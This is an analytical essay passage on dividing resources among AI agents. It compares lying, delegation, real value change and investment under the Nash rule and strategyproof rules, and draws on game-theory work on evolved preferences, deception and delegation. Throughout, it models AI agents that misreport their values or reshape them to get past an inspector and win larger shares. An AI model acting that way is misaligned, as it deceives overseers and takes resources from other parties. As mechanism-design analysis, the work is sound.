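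The divider would also have to decide how far back to look. The paperclip maker changed its values twice, so it has two earlier sets. To respect every earlier set, the divider would need a complete record of them, and it would still have to choose between them when they conflicted.

B's best reply is that A chose its new values because they would get it more of what it valued before, and that B bore the loss. A seems to have gained nothing if we judge only by its new values, since it has 50 points, exactly what an equal slice would be worth, but by its old values it gained 12.5. Some philosophers object in a similar way to compensating people who deliberately cultivate expensive tastes. With points, A can't gain by wanting everything more, but it can cultivate a taste for the region that B wants.

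B's argument is strongest when an agent has a strategic reason to change. A's old self gains from the move to 66.7 only if its old aims still get more than four fifths of the share's value. So an agent that changes for this reason and then asks the divider to respect its new values is still mostly pursuing what it wanted before. An agent that has acquired new aims has a better claim to be treated as it is now, but its old self would usually have lost from the change, so it is less likely to have changed to influence the division.

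### Four ways to arrive at the same valuation

The divider may see 66.7 for X and 33.3 for Y because A lied, sent a delegate with those values, changed its own values, or invested in making X more useful. The rule gives the same share in each case, but how much the share is worth to A depends on who controls it and which values are used to judge the result.

| What A does | Who controls the share | Values that measure the gain | Worth to A |
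|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to a divider that relies on reports | A, unchanged | A's, unchanged | 62.5 |
| Sends a delegate | A, once the delegate hands the share over | A's, unchanged | 62.5, less the delegate's fee |
| Changes its own values | The changed A | A's old values | 62.5k |
| Makes X twice as useful to itself | A, with the same aims | A's, with X now worth 100 and Y still 50 | 75, less the cost |

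Using a delegate gives A the advantages of lying, even under perfect inspection, if the inspector examines only the delegate, because A still uses the share as it intended. If the delegate keeps a fraction of the share as a fee, A gains as long as the fee is below a fifth, the same threshold as for the retained fraction. If the delegate decides how to use the share, A faces the same risk as if it had changed itself. To prevent this, the divider has to inspect whoever will control the resources, which for current AI agents often means a developer or an owner.

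A's best delegate values X at just under B's 70 points, for the same reason that claiming this value was A's best lie. Chakravorty (2018), in *Representation in Multi-Issue Delegated Bargaining*, reaches a similar result for two parties that take turns making offers on two issues. Earlier work had found that a party does best with a representative who shares its preferences. When Chakravorty let one issue be larger than the other, the best representative was the one most like the rival, although in some cases a representative with the party's own preferences did equally well.

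A contract can also give a delegate the right preferences, so no one has to find or build a delegate that already has them. In *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024), the best contract pays the delegate a small part of any agreement and a large bonus if the talks fail. The delegate then has little to fear from failure, so it can hold out for more. Such a contract would be less useful in a division by points, because a divider assigns the shares and there are no talks to break off.

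Investment is different because it makes A's resources more useful by the values A already had. Suppose A learns to build telescopes that work twice as well on X. In A's old points, X is now worth 100 and Y is still worth 50. Scaling these to a total of 100 gives 66.7 and 33.3 again, so A gets Y and a quarter of X. In the old points, that share is worth 50 plus 25, or 75, which is more than A would have got even by lying successfully.

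The earlier comparison between a real value change and learning algebra is therefore limited, because merely coming to prefer X doesn't help an agent do more of what it already wanted to do, as learning algebra does for a student.

The bound on real changes doesn't apply to investment. Under equal slices, which are strategyproof, learning to build better on X would also take A from 50 points to 75, since half of X would then be worth 50 and half of Y 25. B would lose nothing. Investment doesn't have to hurt B under the Nash rule either. If A learned to make Y twice as useful instead, it would still receive exactly Y, now worth 100 in its old points, and B would keep its 70 points.

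### What the study of investment adds

Economists have long asked whether a rule for allocating resources leads people to prepare for it in a useful way. In most of this work the agents can pay for what they receive, so their gains and losses can be added up in money. Suppose A's and B's points were money. A's investment in X brings A 25 and costs B 17.5, so together they gain 7.5. The investment is worthwhile overall only if it costs less than 7.5, but A will make it at any cost below 25.

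If A had to compensate B for B's loss, A would keep only 7.5 of the gain and would invest only when doing so raised their combined benefit. Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment*, trace this principle to William Rogerson's 1992 work. He studied Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which choose the outcome with the highest total value and charge each participant for its effect on the others. Under these mechanisms, one bidder's investment is profitable if and only if it raises total welfare.

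*Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2015) shows that any rule that allocates resources efficiently once agents' values are fixed leads them to invest efficiently beforehand if and only if it is strategyproof. A nearly strategyproof rule gives nearly efficient incentives to invest. In *Investment Incentives in Labor Market Matching* (2014), Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers apply this to labour markets, where workers learn skills before employers hire them. The stable matching that is best for workers gives them nearly efficient incentives to acquire skills.

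These theorems don't apply directly to the Nash rule, which maximises a product of utilities and involves no payments. But they support a broader point, which the running example also illustrates, that a rule that rewards lies can also reward investments that make others lose more than the investor gains. The theorems are less informative about real changes of values, because they treat an agent's new valuation as what the resources are truly worth to it. An investor that raises the value of a licence to 3 has something worth 3, but when A comes to like X more, its land is no more useful than before by A's old values.

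Strategyproofness is less reassuring when a rule only approximates the best outcome. Akbarpour and colleagues imagine several owners who want to fit their items into a container of limited size. One rule packs the most valuable combination that fits, unless a single item makes up at least 99 percent of the total value, in which case it packs only that item. The rule never loses more than 1 percent of the possible value, and with suitable prices no owner gains by lying.

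Now one owner has a nearly worthless item that would fit alongside another item worth 1. The owner makes a tiny profit by spending 200 to raise its item's value to slightly more than 200. The rule then packs only that item, although both would still fit. After subtracting the 200, the two owners are left with almost nothing, when they could have had a value of 1. The formal results require payments and exclude the additive points used here, but the same danger could arise when a division of resources is so large that a computer can solve it only approximately. An agent might make a change that leaves its own share the same but makes everyone else's worse.

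Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, study a case without payments. For example, a university wants to admit able students, and applicants can improve their ability before the university measures it. Improving from ability θ to t lowers an applicant's payoff by γ(t − θ)²/2, where γ sets how hard it is to improve. Admission is worth 1 to every applicant. If γ is 2, no applicant will improve by more than one unit, because a one-unit improvement already lowers the payoff by 1, the full value of admission.

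Augias and Perez-Richet prove that a fixed pass mark is best when high ability is rarer than low ability in the relevant range. A lottery that favoured higher scores would give applicants who already pass a reason to do better, which a pass mark does not. But it would also reject some applicants who had worked to improve, and discourage others near the bottom from trying. Under that condition, these losses are always greater than the gain. The university should set the mark above the lowest ability it would willingly accept, so that weaker applicants have to improve more to pass. Applicants who improve then stop exactly at the mark.

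As in a verification-based division, agents really change, and then the inspector accurately measures what they have become. The applicants also stop at the pass mark, much as A's best move is to stop just short of B's 70. But the recommendation of a pass mark does not apply to dividing resources, because the applicants all want the same thing, their work does not change how much they want it, and the university values the improvement for its own sake.

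A divider of regions has no reason to prefer an A that values X at 66.7 to one that values it at 50. It would prefer that changing one's values were harder, since fewer agents would do it. The university, however, is worse off when improvement is harder. A government that rewarded AI agents for coming to care about other people would be closer to the university's position, because it would want the change it was rewarding.

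All these comparisons become harder when rivals can see an investment and react to it. Tomoeda gives the example of two telecom firms bidding for a radio licence in an auction where the price rises until one firm drops out. Each firm can invest beforehand to make the licence more valuable to itself, and one can do so more cheaply than the other. If the more efficient firm invests and wins, the licence is worth 3 to it and the investment costs 1.5, for a net gain of 1.5. The less efficient firm can at best raise the value to 2 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1.

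The less efficient firm can still win by investing first. Once it visibly values the licence at 2, the efficient firm would have to pay 2 to outbid it, more than the 1.5 it could make. So the efficient firm stays out, and its rival gets the licence for nothing. Bidding one's real value is the best strategy in this auction, and the less efficient firm never lies. It gains from investing because this changes what the other firm does. Tomoeda proves that no efficient rule can exclude such bad outcomes if agents can invest only before the allocation.

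The problem disappears in the auction if firms can also invest after winning. The efficient firm can then bid up to 1.5 before spending anything, so its rival would have to pay at least 1.5 for a licence that can earn it only 1. Tomoeda shows that when later investment is possible, an efficient rule leads to efficient investment in every equilibrium if and only if it is commitment-proof. AI agents that could learn to use their regions after receiving them would have a similar reason to wait. But an agent that changes its values to win a larger share has to do so before the division, because a later change wouldn't increase its share.

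## Models and experiments with visible and hidden preferences

Long before anyone proposed inspecting an AI's values, economists had formal models of agents that gain from having different preferences. In some models, evolution selects the preferences, and in others, someone picks a representative who already has them. In both, the advantage depends on who can see the preferences.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

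In older evolutionary models, each agent inherits a fixed action, and actions that earn more become more common. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a different method, now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*, in which agents inherit preferences instead:

1. Two agents from a large population meet, each with its own preferences.
2. Each agent acts to satisfy its preferences as well as it can, given what it knows or expects about the other.
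3. Their actions determine their *material payoffs*, such as money, food or offspring, which may not be what they wanted.
4. Preferences whose holders earn higher material payoffs spread, either because successful agents have more descendants or because others imitate them.

*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes the usual test of whether a preference will last. The test starts with a population in which almost everyone has the preference and a few mutants have a different one. The original preference is stable if its holders earn more than the mutants while the mutants are rare.

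*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, uses a game that Helmut Bester and Güth introduced in 1998. In one version, an agent chooses a number a, its rival chooses b, and the agent's material payoff is a(12 − a − b). They could be two firms selling a and b units of the same product at a price of 12 − a − b, which falls as either sells more.

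An agent that wants only its own payoff does best to choose (12 − b)/2. Two such agents each choose 4 and earn 16. Now suppose one agent is spiteful and wants to maximise its lead over its rival. The difference between their payoffs is a(12 − a) − b(12 − b), so the spiteful agent chooses 6 whatever its rival does. A rival that can see this does best to choose 3 instead of 4.

| Agent | Rival | Agent's choice | Rival's choice | Agent's payoff | Rival's payoff |
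|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Visibly spiteful | Ordinary | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Secretly spiteful | Ordinary | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Spiteful | Spiteful | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The visibly spiteful agent earns 18, more than it could if it cared only about its own payoff. If its spite is hidden, the rival expects an ordinary agent and chooses 4, and the spiteful agent earns only 12. Spite raises the agent's payoff only because the rival gives way, not because the agent chooses better. The other side gives way for the same reason when an agent visibly insists on $80 out of $100.

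As in that example, the advantage shrinks as more agents adopt the same preference. If a fraction p of the population is visibly spiteful, a spiteful agent earns 18(1 − p) on average and an ordinary one earns 16 − 7p. The two are equal when p is 2/11, or about 18 percent. Everyone then earns about 14.7 on average, less than the 16 they would earn if nobody were spiteful.

Milder preferences can take over the whole population. Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus α times its rival's, where α is negative for spite and positive for altruism. DiGiovanni and colleagues report a result by Alex Possajennikov which implies that the only stable α in this game is −1/3. Everyone then chooses 4.5 and earns 13.5. But if each agent's effort helps the other, altruism spreads. With a payoff of a(12 − a + b/2), the stable α is +1/3, and each agent earns 67.5, compared with 64 if both cared only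 about themselves.

### How often a visible distortion pays

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) extends this result beyond spite and this particular game. It proves that in almost every game, for almost every kind of distortion of an agent's preferences, some amount of the distortion raises the agent's material payoff.

Let x be the agent's action, y its rival's, and Π(x, y) the agent's material payoff. Let τ measure how far its preferences depart from Π, so that an agent with τ = 0 simply maximises Π. A small change in τ then alters the agent's payoff at the rate

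(∂Π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dτ).

The left-hand term is the effect of the change in the agent's own action, and the right-hand term is the effect of the rival's response. At τ = 0 the agent chooses the x that maximises Π, so ∂Π/∂x is zero and the left-hand term disappears. The right-hand term is zero only by coincidence. A slight distortion therefore has almost no direct effect on Π, but the rival's response raises or lowers Π noticeably. If the response lowers Π, a slight distortion in the opposite direction raises it.

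In the game above, an agent with α = −0.1 chooses about 4.26 instead of 4. If the rival stayed at 4, this would lower the agent's payoff by 0.07. But the rival cuts back to 3.87, and that cut adds 0.55 to the agent's payoff.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agents can see each other's preferences.
- They choose from a continuous range, and their payoffs vary smoothly with their choices.
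- They play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences, and this equilibrium shifts smoothly as the preferences change.
- The rival's own preferences are undistorted.

The theorem implies that a population won't settle on pure payoff maximisation if preferences that yield higher payoffs always spread faster than those that yield lower ones. It doesn't imply that large distortions raise the payoffs of those who have them, or that everyone benefits once distortions are common.

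*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) works out which distortions win. The direction depends on three effects: whether the rival's action helps or harms the agent, whether more of one agent's action makes the other want to do more or less, and whether the preference makes its holder do more or less. Multiplying their signs gives the sign of the winning distortion. When firms compete, all three are negative for altruism, so the product is negative and spite wins. When efforts help each other, all three are positive and altruism wins.

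They also give conditions under which the population converges on a single preference from any starting mix that contains every possible preference. Each pair of preferences must lead to exactly one equilibrium. Repeatedly eliminating preferences that earn less than some alternative against every remaining preference must also leave only one.

In these models, agents have *observable preferences*, which other agents can see and respond to. When resources are divided by verified values, an agent can benefit from a change in its values even if the inspector shows them only to the divider. If A comes to value X at 66.7, the Nash rule gives A more because the rule itself responds to A's new values. Keeping the inspection results secret would stop B from responding to A, but it would not remove A's gain.

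Selection can also change which values are common, even if no agent or developer plans to influence the division. An A that values X at 66.7 receives more land than an A that values the regions equally. If developers kept copying the agents that brought back the most land, agents of the first kind would spread, and an inspector would find no strategic motive.

An agent may also refuse a change that selection would favour. *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) compares selection with deliberate choice as explanations of economic institutions. In evolutionary models, a payoff of 18 counts in full whatever the agent then does with it, so the retained fraction is in effect always 1. An agent deciding whether to change its own values has to consider what its changed self will do with the 18.

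### When nobody can see the preferences

Two papers from 2001, one by Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya and the other by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, study agents who know nothing about each other's preferences. Both find that any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so each agent acts as if it wanted only its own payoff, even if it wants something else.

In a large population, a rare mutant meets almost only ordinary agents. They can't see that it is different, so they treat it like everyone else. The mutant then earns most by choosing the best reply to what they already do, and a preference that leads it to do anything else lowers its payoff. The secretly spiteful agent in the table loses four points this way.

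Alger and Weibull conclude that evolution favours material self-interest only when preferences are private, the population is large, and rare types almost never meet each other. If preferences are visible, self-interest is unstable in nearly all games. But self-interest is stable when an agent's payoff depends only on its own actions, since there is nobody to influence.

Population size matters because a preference spreads when its holders earn more than other agents. The secretly spiteful agent earns 12 and its rival earns 8. In a large population, this barely changes the average for ordinary agents, which stays close to 16, so spite dies out. But if these two agents are the whole population, the spiteful one earns 4 more than its rival and its preference spreads, although both earn less than before. Heller and Mohlin (2019) note in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that finite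 populations can favour spiteful behaviour. Hiding preferences may therefore give less protection against spite when a handful of AI systems compete for resources than when thousands do.

If agents of the same type often meet, selection instead favours agents that partly care about what would happen if others acted as they do. Two firms that each sold 3 would earn 18 apiece, so a group whose members sell 3 and deal mainly with one another can do well without seeing anyone's preferences. The same might be true of copies of one AI model that mostly dealt with each other.

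### How visible preferences can remove waste

With visible preferences, the population ended up with α = −1/3 and earned 13.5 each, when everyone could have earned 18. In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied games with finitely many actions and allowed agents to have any preferences, not only different weights on the rival's payoff. They showed that in these games, however, every stable outcome is efficient if agents can see each other's preferences.

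Suppose two agents each choose between a high road and a low road. They earn 3 each if both choose high, 2 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population where everyone chooses low, no agent gains by switching alone. Now suppose a few mutants appear that are indifferent between all outcomes, so any choice satisfies them. They choose low with ordinary agents and high with one another. They earn 2 with ordinary agents, like everyone else, and 3 among themselves, so they spread.

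Arthur Robson described this mechanism in 1990, and economists call it the *secret handshake*. It works only if the mutants can recognise each other. If preferences are hidden, a mutant that chose high would nearly always meet someone who chose low, and would earn nothing.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reach a different result from Heifetz and colleagues partly because they ask a different question. Heifetz and colleagues show that some distortion would outperform plain payoff maximisation, while Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya identify the outcomes that survive when every possible preference can compete. Spiteful firms can invade a population of ordinary firms, but agents that are spiteful to outsiders and restrained with one another can then invade the spiteful population.

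DiGiovanni and colleagues doubt that this second invasion would happen so easily. Agents that use the secret handshake have to recognise each other and switch between two behaviours, so they are more complex than agents that always do the same thing. If this complexity lowers their fitness, the loss can exceed the gain from the handshake. The objection seems weaker for AI agents that can compare programs with little computation than for animals that need larger brains to recognise each other.

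They also question the assumption that agents always choose the best reply to the preferences they see. A firm that visibly commits to selling 4, whatever its rival wants, would leave the spiteful agent with 12. If agents can commit this way, spiteful or altruistic preferences are no longer the only stable strategies. If maximising a utility function costs more than following a fixed action, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the ordinary equilibrium action every time.

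In simulations with several games, the spiteful and altruistic preferences returned when DiGiovanni and colleagues penalized agents heavily enough for each rule that applied to only one game. With this penalty, an agent that had to learn a separate action for every game did worse than one that applied the same preferences in all of them. An AI agent that bargains in many settings resembles these simulated agents more than an agent that bargains once does.

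### When others see the preferences only some of the time

Suppose a rival sees the agent's preferences with probability p and otherwise assumes the agent is ordinary. The spiteful agent that always chooses 6 earns 18 when seen and 12 when not, for an average of 12 + 6p, which is more than the ordinary 16 only if p is above two thirds. An agent with a milder preference, which always prefers to choose 4.2, earns 16.38 when seen and 15.96 when not, so it averages more than 16 once p is above about 10 percent. Still milder distortions are advantageous at even lower probabilities.

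Heifetz and colleagues find the same in a worked example with three kinds of imperfect visibility. In the first, agents see each other's preferences perfectly in some meetings and not at all in others. In the second, they always see them, but with errors. In the third, they can send costly signals about what they want. Distorted preferences survive in all three for almost all values of the model's parameters. Heifetz and colleagues couldn't prove this for games in general, because a game with partly hidden preferences often has many equilibria close together, and different equilibria can lead to opposite conclusions.

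Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied preferences that agents see with probability p. Only efficient outcomes are stable when p is high enough, and only Nash equilibria are stable when p is zero. For values of p in between, these two requirements can conflict, and there may be no stable outcome.

Surprisingly, they also find that even when p is very small, *strict* Nash equilibria, in which any agent that deviated alone would do worse, may be unstable. In a simplified version of the two-road example, both agents see each other's preferences in 1 percent of meetings, and neither sees anything in the rest. Mutants that choose high only when they recognise each other earn 3 in 1 percent of their meetings with one another and 2 in all their other meetings. They never do worse than ordinary agents and sometimes do better, so the low-road equilibrium is unstable.

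Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on how much agents learn from a signal when they receive one. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive it.

Suppose 51 percent of mutants and 49 percent of ordinary agents carry a flag. If mutants make up 1 percent of the population, about 99 percent of flagged agents are ordinary. A mutant that chose high whenever it saw a flag would almost always earn nothing instead of 2. The equilibrium therefore survives frequent but vague signals, although rare and conclusive ones can upset it.

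The distinction matters for inspections of AI agents, whose measured values currently vary a lot with context. Other agents seeing these measurements would probably give them little weight, as the agents in Pardo's model do with weak signals. But a divider that applied the Nash rule to the same measurements would treat them as exact, so an agent could gain by shifting its measured values.

### When agents can learn to deceive

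Critics of the indirect approach have long objected that if a visible preference brings rewards, selection will also favour agents that only appear to have it. Heller and Mohlin therefore let preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together in their model.

In their model, each agent has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels bring a larger deduction from the agent's payoff. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees the other agent's preferences and can make that agent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

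Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate, but one of them would earn 4 by cheating while the other cooperates. Heller and Mohlin call the extra 1 the *deviation gain* (g). Let k be the cost of a higher level and q the chance that it deceives an agent of the lowest level. An agent at the higher level loses k in every meeting and gains g in a fraction q of them, so deception is profitable if qg > k, or g > k/q. The lowest value of k/q among all the levels is the *effective cost of deception*.

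If a level costs 0.3 and allows deception half the time, its effective cost is 0.6. This is less than the gain of 1, so deceivers invade and cooperation isn't stable. If the level instead costs 0.6, its effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation survives.

Heller and Mohlin prove that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the deviation gain is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The result applies to generic games, meaning those whose payoffs satisfy no special equality, and requires an action that can hold a rival below the efficient payoff. In these stable populations, everyone stays at the lowest level of sophistication and nobody deceives anyone.

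An inspector could support such an outcome by raising the cost of deception or lowering its chance of success, either of which raises k/q. The more a successful lie is worth, the stricter the inspection must be.

DiGiovanni and colleagues object that this proof also relies on the secret handshake, so complexity costs could block it. Heller and Mohlin also assume that two agents of the same level see each other's preferences perfectly, and they stress that their conclusion depends on this. The model would therefore not fit two advanced AI systems that couldn't read each other, even if both could read simpler systems well.

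### When there is only a fixed amount to divide

Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient if it maximises the sum of the material payoffs. When two agents divide a fixed sum of money and waste none of it, every division has the same total, so all divisions are efficient, from an equal split to giving one agent everything. Even if the efficiency theorems applied, they would not rule out any of these divisions.

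Deception can also persist in such conflicts. Games like rock-paper-scissors, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, are not generic, so the main theorem doesn't cover them. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population for rock-paper-scissors in which agents with different levels of sophistication coexist. The more sophisticated agents beat the simpler ones, but their extra sophistication uses up what they win. All the agents therefore do equally well, and the resources that go into deception produce nothing.

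Bargaining over $100 is a mixed case, because the agents can also fail to agree. With no divider to impose a split, the population reached a balance in which 40 percent of agents were ordinary and the rest insisted on $80, and both kinds earned $32 on average. A new kind of agent that could recognise both might take $80 from ordinary agents, accept $20 from insistent ones and split equally with its own kind. It would earn an average of $44 in the old population and $50 whenever it met its own kind, so such agents could spread and bring the failed negotiations to an end. But a population in which one side always took $80 and the other always accepted $20 would be just as efficient as one that always split equally.

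Dividing regions differs again, because the total value depends on who gets what. In the running example, the honest division is worth 50 to A and 70 to B, a total of 120. If A's valuation of X changes to 66.7, the total falls to 115 by the original values. If B's valuation of X also changes, to 51, the total falls to about 80. Selection for efficiency would work strongly against both valuations changing but only weakly against A's changing alone, although B loses 17.5 points when only A's changes.

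It is also unclear how selection for efficiency would work through a divider. The secret handshake requires an agent to treat its own kind differently from others, but an inspector records one valuation for each agent and the divider applies the same rule to all of them. Agents could spare one another only if their values depended on whom they faced and the inspection recorded this.

The Nash rule does protect agents when they are in complete conflict. Suppose A and B both value X at 70 points and Y at 30. Whatever values A adopts, the rule guarantees B at least 50 points by B's values. A's original values were the same as B's, so by those values A gets at most 50 points, which is what an equal split would have given it. A therefore gains nothing by really changing its values. The same argument works with more agents if all the others share A's original valuation. Between two agents, manipulation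 under this rule redistributes only what they gain from wanting different things.

### Choosing a representative's preferences

In strategic delegation, people deliberately choose the preferences of someone who acts for them. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed in 1987 how a firm's owner can benefit from a manager who doesn't maximise profit. In the two-firm game, an owner can reward a manager for sales as well as profit. If the manager treats each unit as worth 3 more than its price and the rival maximises profit, the manager sells 6, the rival cuts its sales to 3 and the owner earns 18 instead of 16, before paying the manager.

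Both owners have this incentive. If each chooses the best contract given the other's, their managers act as if each unit were worth an extra 2.4. Both firms then sell 4.8, and each owner's profit falls to about 11.5. An owner who alone gave up the aggressive manager would earn even less, so neither wants to.

Results about delegation apply more directly to a developer that trains an agent to negotiate than to an agent that rewrites itself, because the manager hands the profit to an owner whose wishes never changed.

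Contracts such as the one Kirstein recommends can have a similar effect in bargaining. Suppose two parties would normally split $100 equally, but one hires a delegate who gets 10 percent of the winnings, or $6 if there is no deal. The delegate won't accept less than $60, because its share would then be less than $6. The Nash solution splits the remaining $40 equally, so the delegate's side gets $80. The delegate keeps $8, and the party that hired it gets $72 instead of $50.

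The delegate's minimum depends only on the ratio between the two payments. A contract that pays 1 percent of the principal's share, or 60 cents if the talks fail, leads to the same $80 but costs the principal only 80 cents, which is why the best share for the delegate is small. Kirstein's optimal contract does not depend on the delegate's bargaining skill. But if both sides offered the 10 percent contract, their delegates would together demand at least $120. The talks would fail, and each principal would get nothing and owe its delegate $6.

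The harm from delegation also depends on what the delegates control if the talks fail. For example, two nations might each appoint an agent to negotiate how much they will spend on something that benefits both, such as cleaner air. Each nation prefers an agent whose preferences differ from its own. If the agents only negotiate, and the nations decide what to spend if the talks fail, both nations do better than if they had each decided without negotiating.

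If the agents also decide what to spend when negotiations fail, both nations do worse than when they keep that decision for themselves, and may even do worse than if they had never negotiated. A nation can gain by appointing an agent that cares little about clean air, because that agent can credibly threaten to spend almost nothing. But when both nations appoint such agents, each faces the other's threat.

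### What people do in delegation experiments

In theory, contracts that the other side can see work very differently from contracts it can't. Michael Katz argued in 1991 that a hidden contract has no value as a commitment, for the same reason that hidden spite doesn't make a rival give way. But experiments suggest that people respond to a delegate even when they can't see its instructions.

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a split of some money, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In experiments without delegates, about half of proposers offer an equal split, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent.

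The proposer's share rose when a delegate made the offer, whether using a delegate was required or optional. Commitment can't explain this, because the proposer wasn't using the delegate to commit to anything. Perhaps responders are less willing to reject an unfair offer when doing so would also hurt the delegate.

Delegation by the responder had the opposite effect when the proposer couldn't observe it. The responder's share fell because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. Agents in the evolutionary models instead assume that a rival is ordinary when they can't see its preferences. An AI delegate with hidden preferences might likewise do worse because of what others believe about AI agents, and its developer would then benefit from an inspection that proved those beliefs wrong.

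Experimental results on managers' contracts have also differed from the theory. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) describes an experiment in which owners of two competing firms chose between paying their managers for profit alone and adding a sales bonus. Owners rarely chose the bonus, although theory predicts that both should. Their choice was sensible because the managers didn't play the predicted equilibrium when only one firm offered a bonus.

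In the two-firm game, the advantage of an aggressive manager disappears if the rival gives way slightly less than predicted. A manager who sells 6 earns the owner more than 16 only if the rival cuts its sales from 4 to below 3.33. The predicted cut is to 3. If the rival cuts only half as much, to 3.5, perhaps because it resents being pushed, the aggressive firm earns 15.

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, included games in which one agent's greater effort makes the other want to do more too. In such games, principals should give their agents cooperative incentives, just as evolution favours altruism. The principals in the experiment didn't, but their agents were already cooperating more than the equilibrium predicted, so the incentives may have had little to add.

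All these experiments tested people, whose resentment and sense of fairness can make a strategy less effective than it would be against a pure payoff maximiser. AI agents may be less resistant to such strategies if developers train them only to maximise profit. Contracts may also not work on them, since Zhou and Ackerman found that promising a model an outcome it preferred barely improved its work. If so, the developer would have to train the preferences it wanted into the delegate, where an inspector could find them.

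## What each regime rewards and punishes

A divider can use a strategyproof rule or one that agents can manipulate, and it can apply either rule to the agents' reports or to the values an inspector finds. The table compares the four combinations in the running example, with equal slices as the strategyproof rule and the Nash rule as the manipulable one. It assumes that inspections are perfect, that lying carries no penalty in the report-based regime, and that B neither lies nor changes its values.

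| Rule and evidence | Does lying pay A? | Does a real change pay A? | What an honest B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slices, reports | No | No | 50 |
| Nash rule, reports | Yes, by up to 14.3 points | Never more than the same lie | 70 if A is honest, as little as 50 if A lies |
| Nash rule, verified values | No | Yes, if A's retained fraction is high enough | 70 if A stays the same, as little as 50 if A changes |
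| Equal slices, verified values | No | No | 50 |

Under equal slices or any other strategyproof rule, an agent can't gain by lying about its preferences, so it can't gain by really changing them either, and inspection doesn't alter its incentives. Inspection would mainly help agents that misreport by mistake, as many people did in the cake-cutting experiment at the University of Essex.

Under the Nash rule, the worst that can happen to B is the same whether A lies or changes. But more agents would lie than change, because any agent in A's position can lie without losing anything, while a real change to 66.7 benefits only an agent whose old aims still get more than four fifths of the share's worth. All else being equal, B should therefore prefer the inspection.

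If A keeps its values and reports them truthfully, it gets 50 in all four arrangements. It never loses anything it already had by being honest, but under the Nash rule it passes up a gain that a less scrupulous agent would take.

### When better inspections replace lies with real changes

Real inspections miss some lies. Suppose the inspector catches a liar with probability p, and a caught liar gets nothing. If A claims 66.7 for X, the lie is worth 62.5(1 − p) on average, compared with 50 for honesty. A real change to the same values is worth 62.5k, where k is the retained fraction.

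| A's retained fraction | Chance of catching a lie | Lying | Changing | Honesty | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 59.4 | 56.3 | 50 | Lie |
| 0.9 | 30% | 43.8 | 56.3 | 50 | Change |
| 0.7 | 5% | 59.4 | 43.8 | 50 | Lie |
| 0.7 | 30% | 43.8 | 43.8 | 50 | Honesty |

The same improvement in inspection can make one agent honest and lead another to change its values. Lying is worse for an agent than changing its values once p is above 1 − k, and worse than honesty once p is above 0.2. An agent with k = 0.9 therefore switches from lying to changing its values when p passes 0.1, while an agent with k = 0.7 switches from lying to honesty when p passes 0.2.

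B gains 17.5 points when A becomes honest, but nothing when A changes its values instead. B may even lose slightly from that change if the divider gives a caught liar's share to B. In that case, B gets 54.9 points on average when A lies with a 5 percent risk of being caught, and 52.5 when A has really changed its values.

These results depend on the penalty for lying. If a caught liar still received its honest share of 50, A would have nothing to lose by lying. An A with a k of 0.7 would lie unless the inspector was certain to catch it, and an A with a k of 0.9 would switch from lying to changing its values only when p reached 50 percent. But heavy penalties also punish honest agents when a noisy inspection mismeasures them.

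Companies face a similar choice when their earnings fall short of a target. They can adjust the accounts, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay what they owe. Or they can raise this year's actual earnings by cutting research or advertising, and report them accurately. A perfect audit would expose the false assumption but confirm the earnings that came from the cuts.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for both methods in 8,157 firms between 1987 and 2005. The United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company reporting, in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Cohen and colleagues estimated how far each firm's earnings should differ from its cash flow, given its industry, its property and the change in its revenue. They treated any further difference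 as a sign that managers had adjusted the accounts.

By this measure, manipulation of the accounts grew until the Act and then fell significantly, while real manipulation declined before the Act and increased after it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that firms switched to real methods because these are harder to detect, even though they cost shareholders more. They also cite a survey in which 80 percent of managers said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

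Firms also seem to respond to something like the retained fraction. Amy Zang studied 6,680 annual results from firms that had only just met a target and were therefore suspected of managing their earnings, according to a summary from HKUST (2013), a university in Hong Kong. Firms under heavier regulatory scrutiny were more likely to make real changes. Firms in poor financial health or a weak competitive position, which could less easily withstand disruption to their business, were more likely to adjust the accounts.

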